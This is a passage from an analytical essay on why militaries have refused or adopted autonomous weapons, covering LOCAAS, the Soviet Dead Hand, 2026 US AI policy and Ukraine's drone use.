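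Work's explanation needs some caution because he presents LOCAAS as proof that the Pentagon can refuse a risky weapon, which supports his wider argument that it can be trusted with autonomy. He also explains the decision by quoting the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, which came seven years after the Florida test. But the Air Force was seeking an operator's link before the directive existed, so the worry was probably genuine. The Pentagon therefore seems to have refused LOCAAS over reliability. That was fairly reasonable, since a handful of flights could not show how often the software would go wrong over a real battlefield.

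### Self-targeting weapons that forces accepted

Armed forces have accepted many other weapons that find their own targets. In 1943 both the United States and Germany introduced torpedoes that steered towards the sound of a ship or submarine. *Army of None* does not count these homing torpedoes as autonomous weapons, because a crew still chose the target. Two German submarines sank in the winter of 1943–44 when their own torpedoes circled back towards the noise of the submarines' propellers. The German navy kept using the torpedoes but made them start homing later, and had its submarines dive and go silent after firing.

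The Harpy, an Israeli drone that carries a warhead, is much closer to the TASM. It can fly for two and a half hours, covering up to 500 kilometres, and it attacks any enemy radar it detects. The American HARM missile also attacks radars, but it flies for only about four and a half minutes, so somebody has to know about a particular radar before firing it. Israel has sold the Harpy to Chile, China, India, South Korea and Turkey.

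| Weapon | What it attacks | Limits on its search | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homing torpedo | A ship or submarine that a crew has chosen | One short run | Widely adopted |
| CAPTOR, an American mine that releases a torpedo | Submarines | Anchored, with a range of 8,000 yards | In service from 1979 until after the Cold War |
| Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot | Incoming missiles and aircraft | The area around a ship or base, with people supervising | Widely adopted |
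| Sensor Fuzed Weapon | Vehicles in a group that a person has chosen | A few seconds over about 15 acres | Used in Iraq in 2003 |
| Harpy | Radars that are switched on | 2.5 hours and up to 500 km | Sold to five countries |
| TASM | Warships | Hundreds of square miles of sea | Withdrawn in 1994 |
| LOCAAS | Missile launchers, tanks and other vehicles | Up to 30 minutes over 44 to 62 square miles | Never bought |

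The Harpy's task was easier because it searched only for radars, which can be located when they transmit. The United States nevertheless cancelled a similar weapon, Tacit Rainbow, after starting to develop it.

CAPTOR waited in deep, almost empty water and responded only to submarines, not surface ships. Work considers the risk of a mistake extremely low, because there were no civilians at that depth and friendly submarines would know which waters to avoid.

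Speed matters most for defensive weapons. Phalanx, a gun that protects ships, has an automatic mode for when missiles arrive too quickly for its crew to handle. According to ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s, often for this kind of defence. Friendly and civilian aircraft may be flying near the ship or base, but forces accept these weapons because waiting for a person could mean losing the ship, and because supervisors can step in.

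The Sensor Fuzed Weapon suggests a fourth condition, a very short search. Like LOCAAS, it targeted armoured vehicles. Each of its 40 small warheads selected a vehicle without human approval, but a person had already chosen the group of vehicles, and each warhead searched for only a few seconds. By Work's figures, a LOCAAS would have searched an area more than 2,500 times as large.

The TASM did poorly on all four conditions. It could confuse warships with merchant ships, it searched busy seas, and nobody needed it to react faster than a person could. The Navy still bought it, so the conditions are a better guide to whether commanders will want to fire a weapon than to whether a service will buy it. Deveraux (2026), writing for the US Army War College, proposes three missions for autonomous weapons: attacking critical targets, providing protection and denying terrain. Phalanx suits the second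 and CAPTOR the third. The TASM and LOCAAS belong to the first, in which the weapon has to search for its target.

### The return of the long-range anti-ship missile

The United States went without a long-range anti-ship missile for more than twenty years after 1994. Its replacement for the TASM, the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM), can fly up to 500 nautical miles. The Navy also decided to bring back an anti-ship Tomahawk, and in 2016 it asked for $434 million to start modifying 245 missiles. According to DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, the Tomahawks it planned to modify can receive new orders in flight. McGrath, who told Scharre "You've got to talk to the missile," had wanted this feature most.

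LRASM can also operate without a communications link. In a video simulation by Lockheed Martin, its manufacturer, a sailor fires at an enemy cruiser that a satellite has located. The missile loses contact on the way, detects five objects in the area where the cruiser might be, narrows them to three and attacks the one that matches the cruiser. *Army of None* classifies it as semi-autonomous because a person chose the ship. Lockheed once called the missile "autonomous" on its website but dropped the word after a critical New York Times article in November 2014.

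The labels make LRASM and the TASM sound more different than they are. A TASM crew also fired at a ship that somebody had detected, and both missiles may have to search for it alone. The important difference is that LRASM is supposed to recognise the particular ship, though a manufacturer's video is weak evidence of how reliably it does so. If it works as described, the Navy's old doubts were more about accuracy and control than about autonomy.

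Data links have become a less dependable remedy. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* calls the link to an operator the critical weakness of today's unmanned systems, because an enemy can jam it. Even so, according to an analysis from Harvard's Belfer Center, the United States is unlikely to use fully autonomous weapons against a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, for fear of escalation, and policymakers will probably limit them to jobs like gathering intelligence and laying advanced mines, which would be successors to CAPTOR.

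## The Soviet decision to keep people in the nuclear retaliation system

The officers who planned Soviet nuclear retaliation feared that an American first strike would kill the country's leaders before they could order a reply. Soviet engineers designed an automatic trigger, the Dead Hand, that would have launched the missiles without any further human decision. According to the main published accounts, the leadership rejected it in the 1980s and left the final launch decision to a few officers in a bunker, as part of a system called Perimeter. Many writers use both names for the same system, which has caused confusion.

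The evidence for this refusal is thinner than for any other described so far. It consists mostly of what a few retired participants told interviewers after the Cold War, and they contradict one another.

### An order that might never arrive

In the late 1960s a Soviet commission recommended a strategy of absorbing a nuclear attack and then retaliating, according to Podvig's *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025). The Soviet Union had no radars near the United States, so it could not count on detecting incoming missiles early enough to launch its own before they landed. Many of its missiles would probably survive in hardened silos, but they would be useless unless somebody could get a launch order to them.

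*Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995) collects interviews with officials who had worked on this problem. Aleksei Kalashnikov, who had headed the missile forces' science committee, calculated that the country could launch only 2 percent of its missiles after a full-scale attack. The missile forces' own research institute estimated 10 percent. General Andriian Danilevich, who advised the chiefs of the General Staff on doctrine, recalled that planners thought a tenth of the arsenal would be enough to do unacceptable damage. By that standard, the Soviet Union could just about deter an attack if the institute was right, but fell far short if Kalashnikov was. Communications were a large part of the problem. For example, a single military cable connected Moscow with the Far East.

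The danger to the leaders seemed to grow in the early 1980s, when the United States put Pershing II missiles in Europe. Vitalii Kataev, an arms adviser at the Communist Party's headquarters, believed the missiles' only possible target was the leadership in Moscow, because they could not reach most Soviet missile silos.

### What the crew did, and what the sensors would have done

In peacetime, Soviet nuclear forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. In a crisis, leaders could send a "preliminary command" that opened the communication channels. Podvig stresses that this was not an order to launch, so they could send it fairly readily and then wait to see whether nuclear weapons exploded on Soviet territory.

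The preliminary command also gave a reserve command post permission to act if the leaders died. Its officers had to confirm that nuclear explosions had occurred and that they had lost contact with both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post. The journalist David Hoffman, who wrote the best-known account, *The Dead Hand* (2009), gives much the same conditions in a passage quoted in Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon*. He places the officers in concrete globes deep underground. According to an interview broadcast by KPBS (2009), the system would shut itself off if it could still reach the defence ministry.

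The crew would then launch command missiles, which would fly for about 30 minutes and radio launch orders directly to the nuclear missiles below. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) used interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system to describe a test on 13 November 1984. A command missile took off from the Kapustin Yar test site and relayed an order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which left its silo and flew towards Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked the two launches, which were 40 minutes apart, and at first saw nothing remarkable in them.

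The Dead Hand would have used the same command missiles without the crew. Kataev told Hines that a leader would release a central block and hand control to a trigger beside each command missile. Sensors would monitor for the light, ground shock, radiation and change in the air that a nuclear explosion causes. If they detected an attack, the command missile would fire. A person would still have to switch the system on, presumably believing he was about to die, but nobody would have to approve the launch.

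The 1984 test showed that the command missiles worked. The evidence that the automatic trigger was feasible is weaker, since Hines concludes only that engineers designed it and possibly tested a prototype.

### Who turned it down

Viktor Surikov, deputy director of the Soviet Union's main missile research institute, said in an interview that he and his staff had designed the automatic trigger, and that both his director and the party secretary for military industry had approved it (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995, *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*). Marshal Sergei Akhromeev then rejected it on the advice of General Varfolomei Korobushin, a senior officer in the missile forces, and it "was never realized". The interviewers thought Akhromeev must have rejected it after he became chief of the General Staff in September 1984. The summary of the interview gives no reason for his decision.

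Danilevich told Hines that a fully automatic system was dangerous because "automation is automation" and could start a nuclear war by accident. He also thought the Soviet Union had better ways to guarantee retaliation, including mobile missiles, submarines and several command centres that could each send the order. Hoffman similarly told Daily Kos (2009) that the planners had intended full automation and then dropped it as too risky.

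Podvig cites Soviet documents and recollections showing that in the 1980s officials discussed switching on an automatic mode in a period of danger and telling the enemy they had done so, to discourage an attack on the leadership. The idea did not win enough support among the leaders, and according to the same documents the system never operated this way.

Much of what Podvig says about the crew comes from Valery Yarynich, an officer who spent his career on nuclear communications and visited the Perimeter bunkers in the early 1980s. His best-known objection was to the system's secrecy. According to a tribute in West Hawaii Today (2012), he called it utter stupidity to hide a retaliatory system that could deter only an enemy who knew about it. He later came to doubt the practice of keeping missiles ready for immediate launch, but that does not show that he opposed the automatic version when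 his superiors were considering it.

### The witnesses who say it was built

Korobushin, whose advice supposedly stopped the Dead Hand, said in December 1992 that the system existed. He had been in charge of the missile forces' control systems. Hines and Mishulovich, in *Summary of Interview*, record him as saying it could launch all the surviving missiles without anyone pushing a button. When they asked whether an earthquake might set it off, he replied that it was switched off and that the leaders would activate it only in a crisis.

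Korobushin and Surikov cannot both be right if they meant the same device. They may have meant different ones, since Korobushin also mentioned a system from 1977 that could order missile launches. He might have advised against Surikov's design because the forces already had something similar. This is speculation, and nobody seems to have asked Korobushin about Surikov's story.

Kataev supported Korobushin's account, but he is not a fully independent witness because he took part in Korobushin's interview. When Hines questioned Kataev separately six months later, he said the missiles were "definitely operational by the early 1980s". Hines had asked about the missiles, so the answer may not have covered the automatic trigger, although Hines took Kataev to mean both.

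Danilevich's account is not entirely clear either. Earlier in the same interview, he described a command missile that launched after seismic evidence of a massive attack, without mentioning a crew. The transcriber marked the tape as unclear where he seems to say that the automatic idea was not being carried out. But he then says plainly that the idea "was rejected and it was not developed in practice".

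Another general, Iurii Kirshin, considered Danilevich better informed than Korobushin about nuclear strategy, because the General Staff did not share its most sensitive plans with the missile forces. But the man in charge of the control systems ought to have known whether a trigger had been installed, since that is a question about equipment. Akhromeev would have been the best witness. Hines interviewed him in February 1991, but he died later that year, before Korobushin became the first of Hines's interviewees to reveal the system.

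Outside experts have also disagreed. In October 1993 some American intelligence analysts thought such a machine was unlikely but possible, according to the Roanoke Times (1993). *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) lists Blair and the military historian Steven Zaloga among those who believe the automatic trigger became operational. Viktor Yesin, a retired Russian general, has since said that Perimeter still functions and has been improved, but Warrior Maven notes that it is unclear what he meant by "functions" or "improved".

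The Soviet leadership probably rejected the automatic version. The documents support this, and Surikov said his invention had not gone into service, though he had every reason to boast that it had. Some doubt remains because Russia still keeps the system secret, and it could have an automatic mode that is not used.

### Fear of accidents

The only reason for the refusal that a participant clearly stated was fear of an accidental war. The usual example of this danger is the false alarm of 26 September 1983, when Soviet satellites reported several American missiles and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false. That false alarm would not have set off the Dead Hand, because its sensors responded to explosions rather than launches.

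A real but limited explosion was a more serious problem. A single warhead landing near a command centre could produce the flash, shock and radiation together and also cut communications. Podvig reports that Soviet leaders might have assumed that a single explosion was an accident and chosen not to retaliate. With an automatic trigger, engineers would have had to decide in advance how many explosions amounted to a war. Their safety standard also required an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid, and nobody could have tested whether the trigger met that standard in a real nuclear attack.

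The leaders' wish to keep control is a less convincing explanation. Since the early 1970s the General Staff had worked to prevent unauthorised launches, and the automatic version would have suited that aim in one respect, because the leaders alone would have decided whether to switch it on. Perimeter left the final act to junior officers, who might refuse. According to Kirkus Reviews' summary of Hoffman's book, Soviet commanders pushed for a computerised design because they feared that human operators would have pangs of conscience.

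Leaders may still have recoiled from ordering retaliation. Danilevich recalled a 1972 exercise in which Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, had to press a button to order a simulated retaliation. He turned pale, his hand trembled, and he asked the defence minister several times whether it was really only an exercise. This suggests he dreaded nuclear war, but not that he would have objected to a machine that spared him or his successors the decision.

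There is even less evidence that officers thought it unprofessional to hand the decision to a machine. In Surikov's account, the industrial officials approved the design and the soldiers stopped it, which might suggest that the soldiers felt this way. That would have been unusual, since one of the main findings in Hines is that the arms industry usually prevailed over the military. But according to Kirkus's summary, the commanders pushed for automation, and neither Akhromeev nor Korobushin attributed the refusal to an officer's duty in any published statement.

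The Soviet Union also gave up little by keeping people in the system, except certainty that nobody would disobey. Unlike the crew of a ship that relies on Phalanx, Perimeter's crew did not have to react within seconds. They would have been in a hardened bunker after the attack had begun, and a retaliatory strike would have been almost as terrible a few minutes later. The Soviet Union also had no automatic American system to match. The United States had missiles that could broadcast launch orders, but Hines told Danilevich that somebody had to push a button to launch them.

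### How much was left to the crew

Perimeter was a large step towards automation, so the case is only a partial victory for human judgement. Once the command missiles were in the air, the nuclear missiles could launch without any action by their local crews. According to Blair, even the mobile missiles on trucks would fire automatically. In an ordinary launch, many officers across the country would have had a chance to hesitate, but under Perimeter only one small team would.

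It is also uncertain whether that team had a real choice. Blair wrote that the team carried out "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was automatic. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) says that three officers "were to launch" the command missiles when the conditions were met, while Hoffman says they "could" launch them. Podvig considers it unknown how much freedom they had. If their orders were to fire whenever the conditions were met, they added a safeguard only because they might notice something wrong or disobey.

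That possibility still matters because advocates of full automation apparently wanted to remove it. The Soviet Union therefore declined one automated function while adopting nearly all the rest of the system. The United States dealt with the same danger by giving some commanders advance authority to retaliate if they lost contact with Washington, which Blair called its own version of the doomsday machine. This relied less on automation but gave more people the power to start a nuclear war.

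### The American argument since 2019

In 2019 two American nuclear specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed that the United States develop its own AI-based Dead Hand. They argued that faster and stealthier missiles might leave a president too little time to respond. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists compared the idea to the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*. The proposal was in one respect riskier than the Soviet design, which waited for nuclear explosions. To save time, the American system would have to act on warnings of an attack, so a false alarm like the one Petrov caught could trigger it.

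In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to keeping people in control of nuclear weapons, and in November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use them. These are political statements, which later governments can abandon. Russia's nuclear doctrine, as amended in 2024, allows a nuclear response to reliable data on a massive air or missile attack, but Podvig thinks this may be meant to keep opponents uncertain and does not show that Russia prefers to launch on warning. The United States is also modernising its nuclear command system, and the Federation of American Scientists' *On the Precipice* (2026) examines the part AI may play in it. A promise to leave the final decision to people would rule out little of that work, and it might even allow Perimeter if the officers in the bunker had a real choice.

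## Artificial intelligence in the US armed forces

The Soviet leadership apparently turned down the Dead Hand after Soviet engineers had designed it. As of 2026, by contrast, the US president and defence secretary have ordered the armed forces to adopt artificial intelligence (AI) quickly, so any refusal has to come from further down the chain of command, for example from a ship's captain who puts off installing an update.

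These refusals are hard to find because few officers want it known that they are resisting an order. The fullest account of what slows the military's adoption of AI is Steckler's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research centre. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, interviewed officials, manufacturers and Ukrainian soldiers.

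### Orders from the top

The Department of War (2026), the administration's new name for the Defense Department, set out its AI strategy in a memorandum of 9 January. In it, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the services to become an "AI-first" fighting force, which he said meant reinventing how they work as well as adding AI to existing routines. The law firm Holland & Knight, in *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), describes the memorandum as one of three coordinated memoranda on AI, data and innovation that he issued that day.

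President Donald Trump followed on 5 June with an order to the military and intelligence agencies, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and told agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. He gave them 120 days to revise their buying procedures so they could bring in the most advanced models from several companies. But he also required rigorous testing and AI that people can control.

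On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. A memorandum of 30 November gives 1 October 2027 as the date for it to begin operating (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Hegseth named the planning effort Project Agincourt, after the battle of 1415 in which English longbowmen beat a larger French army in armour. The name illustrates the competition claim, with the French as the army that clung to its old equipment, although Vincent points out that France went on to win the war.

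The staffing plans may matter more than the new command's name. Under the memorandum, the planners must direct the services on career fields for robotics by 4 December and nominate a commander by 7 January 2027. Rosen would see this as an attempt to create a promotion path, which the officers who flew DASH never had. Each service will also set up its own component command, as Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*. The new command needs authority from Congress, although according to the memorandum Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not pass a law.

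### What Directive 3000.09 requires

NSPM-11 also directed Hegseth to update the Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons within 90 days and to review them every year. CSIS notes that the rules have never had a fixed revision cycle. The version to be updated is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09. It replaced a 2012 directive and requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

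The 2012 version of the Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons neither banned them nor required a "human in the loop", as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explains. People often misread its sentence about human judgment to mean that a person must approve every attack. The 2023 version keeps that sentence. Harvard Law School's human rights clinic complains in *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* that neither version makes clear what level of judgment is appropriate.

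The directive relies on testing and on approval by senior officials. Tests must show that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or ask the operator for instructions. The old anti-ship Tomahawk, which searched alone over hundreds of square miles, would have had difficulty meeting this rule.

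The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins. They must approve it again before it enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. A substantial change in the software, the targets or the expected countermeasures can require both approvals again.

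Many weapons do not need this review. The three officials do not have to review automatic systems that defend ships and bases against fast or massed attacks, such as Phalanx, if crews supervise them. The directive does not cover mines or cyber weapons. According to the Harvard clinic, high-level officials can also waive the review "in cases of urgent military need".

Nobody outside the Pentagon can tell whether the three officials' review has stopped several weapons or none. A spokesperson would not discuss the review of any particular weapon with DefenseScoop for the article *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

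The deadline for the update was 3 September 2026. By early December no news outlet appeared to have reported a new version, so the 2023 rules were presumably still in force. In June, US senator Gallego (2026) had warned Hegseth in a letter that a rapid rewrite could put American and allied troops at risk if it shortened testing or limited commanders' use of their own judgment. NSPM-11 leaves the content of the update largely open, since it calls for both faster adoption and reliable, controllable weapons without giving priority to either.

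### Anthropic's refusal

The best-known refusal of 2026 came from a supplier, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In January Hegseth ordered that companies selling AI to the Pentagon must accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance inside the United States. In February and March the Pentagon took "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

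The Pentagon was fighting to keep its options open, so this was not a case of a military declining a weapon. The dispute also concerned "autonomous weapons", and Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that people cannot agree on what the term means, so a company and a general could both promise to avoid such weapons and have different machines in mind.

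OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed Pentagon contracts without the guardrails that Anthropic had demanded, according to Steckler, and faced criticism and resignations for it. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, a programme that uses AI to find targets. Google did not renew the contract, but the Pentagon carried on with Maven, and in 2025 Google lifted its ban on AI for weapons. In both cases, a company's refusal affected who supplied the military more than what the military could get. A refusal might limit the military more if only one company had a good enough model.

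The White House has since tried to limit suppliers' power. NSPM-11 tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on or prevent its use. It also orders them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), another law firm's analysis, takes this to mean companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. But agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year, which would let them keep a supplier they cannot easily replace.

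### Drones as assistants to helicopters

The American military does not resist AI in general. Maven helped it strike more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of its war with Iran. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said that image-recognition software had raised the number of targets staff could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude had raised it to 5,000. Strikes averaged about 340 a day, so target processing probably no longer limited the bombing. Steckler, who reports these figures, adds that the strikes have not brought strategic success.

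He finds that autonomous drones have progressed much more slowly, and he uses them to study obstacles he expects in other military AI too. Most of his examples are remotely controlled drones with little AI, so they are good evidence of how the services treat unmanned weapons but only indirect evidence about AI.

His main example of a cultural obstacle is the Army's attempt to pair drones with helicopters. In Iraq in 2006, Apache attack helicopter crews teamed up with drones. A.T. Ball, who commanded the brigade, said this raised the mission success rate from 80 percent to as much as 95 percent. These figures are his recollection, not the result of a controlled trial, but if he was right, the teaming cut failures by up to three quarters.

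From 2014 the Army paired Apaches with the Shadow, an ageing surveillance drone, mainly to replace scout helicopters it was retiring. The Shadow took a long time to launch and could not fly in wind and rain that an Apache could handle. The Apache crews already had too much to do in the cockpit. Some units went to war without their Shadows, and one company commander said he had more reliable aircraft for the job.

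The Army nevertheless kept the arrangement until 2025. It was still publishing papers praising the pairing in 2024, months after announcing the programme's end. Steckler's own squadron won an award in 2021 partly for its commitment to the pairing. He concludes that the Army prefers to add new machines to old ways of fighting, and then refuses to admit when the combination has failed.

The units that left their Shadow drones behind probably did so only because the drones were poor. A 2016 remark by Major General Michael Lundy, who ran the Army's aviation centre, is stronger evidence of a refusal. He argued against investing in more drones: "You get too big and you start taking away from manned platforms." He said this publicly while the Army was still choosing, so the remark is direct evidence of his motive. But he was also defending a budget, and he could fairly point out that the Army already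 had thousands of drones.

### Replicator, testing and Chinese parts

Procurement problems hindered Replicator more than open resistance did. The Biden administration launched the programme in 2023, promising several thousand cheap autonomous systems within two years. By August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds of drones. Most were Switchblades, small flying munitions that cost about $100,000 each, while most of the expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000.

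Replicator had no budget of its own and had to use the services' money and contracts. A committee from the services chose the aircraft, and the Pentagon then made one office responsible for the Switchblade's airframe and another for its munition. DASH had suffered from a similar split. Two officials who worked on Replicator blamed the bureaucracy for the disappointing results, but Steckler does not report that anyone in the services set out to stop Replicator.

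The Pentagon has since given single offices control over whole groups of weapons. This may help, though the F-35 fighter has had a central office since 2001 and still ran more than a decade late and $250 billion over its original cost.

Testing also takes time. In 2012 the Navy hired Northrop Grumman to build a larger version of the Fire Scout, the unmanned helicopter that Grant classed as slowly adopted. It flew a year later, but the Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019. After a series of accidents and several years of upgrades, the Navy decided in 2024 to give it up. The Switchblade went into service faster but did no better, because limited early testing left it unprepared for Russian jamming.

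In May 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its main testing office by nearly 74 percent and its budget by 80 percent. Steckler thinks this could slow adoption, since soldiers will not use machines they distrust. His reasoning is persuasive, because it is much easier for Washington to supply a unit with drones than to make the unit fly them.

Industrial obstacles differ from refusals, because a military that cannot get enough motors has not chosen to go without drones. Chinese drones make up 90 percent of the American commercial market, and the United States depends on China for batteries and rare earth minerals. One manufacturer said that building drones in America was "literally 100 times more expensive" because weapons there may not use Chinese components. The figure sounds exaggerated, but the difference between Ukrainian and American wages alone is about tenfold. A Ukrainian electronics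 company told Steckler that it paid its average worker $500 a month, while a comparable American earns over $5,000.

The Pentagon can still move quickly when it wants a simple weapon. In the summer of 2025 SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps 15 employees, won a $30 million contract for LUCAS, an attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed. American forces were using it in combat less than a year later.

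### Units that tried AI and held back

An Army brigade tried out AI during a realistic exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana, in April 2026 but declined to use it for part of its planning. According to Breaking Defense (2026), an officer named Bell told reporters that the brigade found AI useful in several ways but did not use it to develop courses of action, the alternative plans that a staff prepares for its commander. He said that large language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space".

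This doubt about reliability came from people who had used the tools in demanding conditions, which makes it more convincing than a general dislike of machines. Bell also said that planning needs a skilled staff who understand the art of war, so professional pride may have played a part, but he was willing to let AI test plans that people had made. The refusal may not last long, since it concerned the models available in one spring.

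In a more dramatic but less certain case, a warship's captain postponed an AI-based software update in 2024, while the US Navy was fighting the Houthis of Yemen, because of uncertainty about using it in combat. An unnamed defence official told this to Steckler, who blames a lack of doctrine and training, but a captain expecting missile attacks might have put off any new software.

Other apparent refusals are even weaker examples. The Army suspended VECTOR, an AI tool for personnel work. Haelig, an outside analyst, told DefenseScoop that it was probably "not ready for prime time", but was inferring this from the Army's statement that the tool had no access to historical data. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the Air Force decided to phase out its chatbot, NIPRGPT, after the Pentagon released a shared service, GenAI.mil. That was a replacement, and the Army kept its own tools alongside GenAI.mil.

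In August 2026 an Army official announced the end of an experiment with a dedicated drone battalion in Europe, less than a year after it began. Its soldiers were to return to being airborne infantry, according to Military Times' *US Army to end experimental drone battalion in Europe* (2026). The Army may not have wanted such a unit, or the battalion may have finished its job of learning from drone forces such as Ukraine's and passing on the lessons.

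Units sometimes adopt a tool without changing how they work. Major Daniel Bader's team won an Army competition in 2025 with AI software that wrote the first draft of a plan for testing equipment. Bader writes in *Solving The Wrong Problem* (2026) that the software worked well but did not change the underlying process. Hegseth's strategy warned against using AI this way.

The political scientist Jon Lindsay explains this uneven progress less by culture. He argues that AI suits institutions with orderly data and procedures. Target processing and drafting test plans fit that description fairly well, even in wartime, but a brigade planning a ground battle faces an enemy who is trying to confuse it. The military's own data are often disorderly too. In 2024 the manager of an Army AI project called its data scattered and unlabelled, and an official with the Navy's surface fleet said it captured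 only "miniscule percentages" of what its warships produced. If Lindsay is right, some of what looks like resistance to AI will disappear once the services put their records in order, but the difficulty of ground combat will remain.

Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, sets a similar limit. As an Army Ranger platoon leader in Afghanistan in 2009, he authorised his men to fire on what every report indicated was the enemy. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in the air or on the open sea. In close combat on the ground, he thinks machines should inform a decision to kill but never make it, because they calculate probabilities and cannot judge what people intend.

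His story does not prove this, since the mistake was human and he admits that AI might have caught it by flagging contradictions in the reports. It does show why an officer might insist on keeping the decision. Ramos immediately told his commander that he was responsible, which a machine could not have done. Lieutenant General Lawrence Ferguson, who commands the Army's special operations forces, similarly told a Senate committee in May 2026 that AI was no replacement for human decisions.

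### How Ukraine adopts and drops drones

Ukraine's armed forces, which use about 9,000 drones a day, have far less time for such arguments. Before 2022, Ukraine took one or two years to test and approve an unmanned system; it now takes as little as two weeks. When Steckler asked a soldier about the risk of equipment failing at the front, the soldier answered, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it."

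This works because the drones are cheap and there are plenty of others to try. Many Ukrainian fighters criticised the expensive American models that arrived early in the war, including the Switchblade. Steckler does not count the systems Ukraine has dropped, so the soldier's remark is better evidence of an attitude than of how often Ukraine drops them.

Even Ukraine's leaders resisted some drones at first, according to the analyst Olena Kryzhanivska. They thought small first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through a camera, looked too crude, and later thought the same of drones on fibre-optic cables. Russia gained an early advantage, and demand from the front then overcame the leaders' doubts.

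Ukraine has adopted AI where it makes cheap drones more likely to reach their targets. Steckler cites a CSIS finding that AI-assisted navigation raises the share that do from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells guidance modules for $300. If a drone costs $1,000 and such a module raises its chance of arriving from 15 to 75 percent, a unit would pay about $1,700 for each drone that arrives, module included, instead of about $6,700. Each hit would cost more, because the strikes are still imprecise.

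In many of these drones, the software takes over only if the link fails after the pilot has chosen a target, so they are not autonomous weapons. Drones that choose their own targets would resist jamming better because they would need no link. But a growing number of Ukrainian drones avoid jamming by using a fibre-optic cable, which leaves the pilot in control. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and was still recruiting. Steckler says this is because people still outperform the available autonomous systems. In January 2026, the head of The Fourth Law, who would profit from enthusiasm about drone swarms, called their progress "overstated".

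### What a total war would change

Steckler argues from Ukraine and older wars that a total war with an equal such as China would remove most of the obstacles to AI adoption in the US armed forces. He expects political objections to go first and procurement rules to loosen soon after. He thinks commanders would cling to familiar weapons at first and give them up once they saw the consequences.

This is close to Posen's view that a frightened government can end a military's refusal of a weapon. It is still a forecast, and Ukraine is an imperfect guide because it is fighting for survival on its own territory. The United States usually fights abroad, where war has sometimes changed its forces slowly. In Iraq and Afghanistan, the Army and Marine Corps took several years to begin serious work on a new counterinsurgency doctrine. Troops also made urgent requests for vehicles that could withstand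 mines, and delays of several years led to hundreds of deaths.

Steckler thinks some testing would continue even in a total war, because no commander would accept equipment that endangered his own troops too much. When the United States rushed the B-29 bomber into production in the Second World War, it lost more of the planes to engine trouble than to the enemy. He therefore expects a wartime military to buy large numbers of cheap drones with human pilots rather than wait for the most advanced autonomous ones. Large aircraft such as the Air Force's drone wingmen may be an exception, since they have room for better computers and sensors.

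The shortage of parts would probably last longest. Congress could approve the money for millions of drones in a week, but American factories would still rely on China for batteries and rare earth minerals. They would also need large numbers of simple chips, and China is on track to control the world market for those. Ukraine still buys Chinese drone components after years of trying to do without them.

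## What the cases share and where they differ

Steckler expects a total war to end most of the American military's resistance to AI. The earlier refusals offer some evidence on whether rivalry and war usually have that effect. Each weapon has its own row in the table because even weapons refused by the same service could end up very differently. A refusal is counted as lasting until the force adopted the weapon or something that did a similar job.

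| Weapon | How well shown to work | Stated reason | Reason historians favour | Who decided | Did a rival threaten? | Substitute | How long | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handguns, Mamluk Egypt | In combat | No official reason known | Disputed: horsemen's status or scarce metal | Part of the elite, against the sultans | Yes, the Ottomans | Bow | Five years at most | War with the Ottomans |
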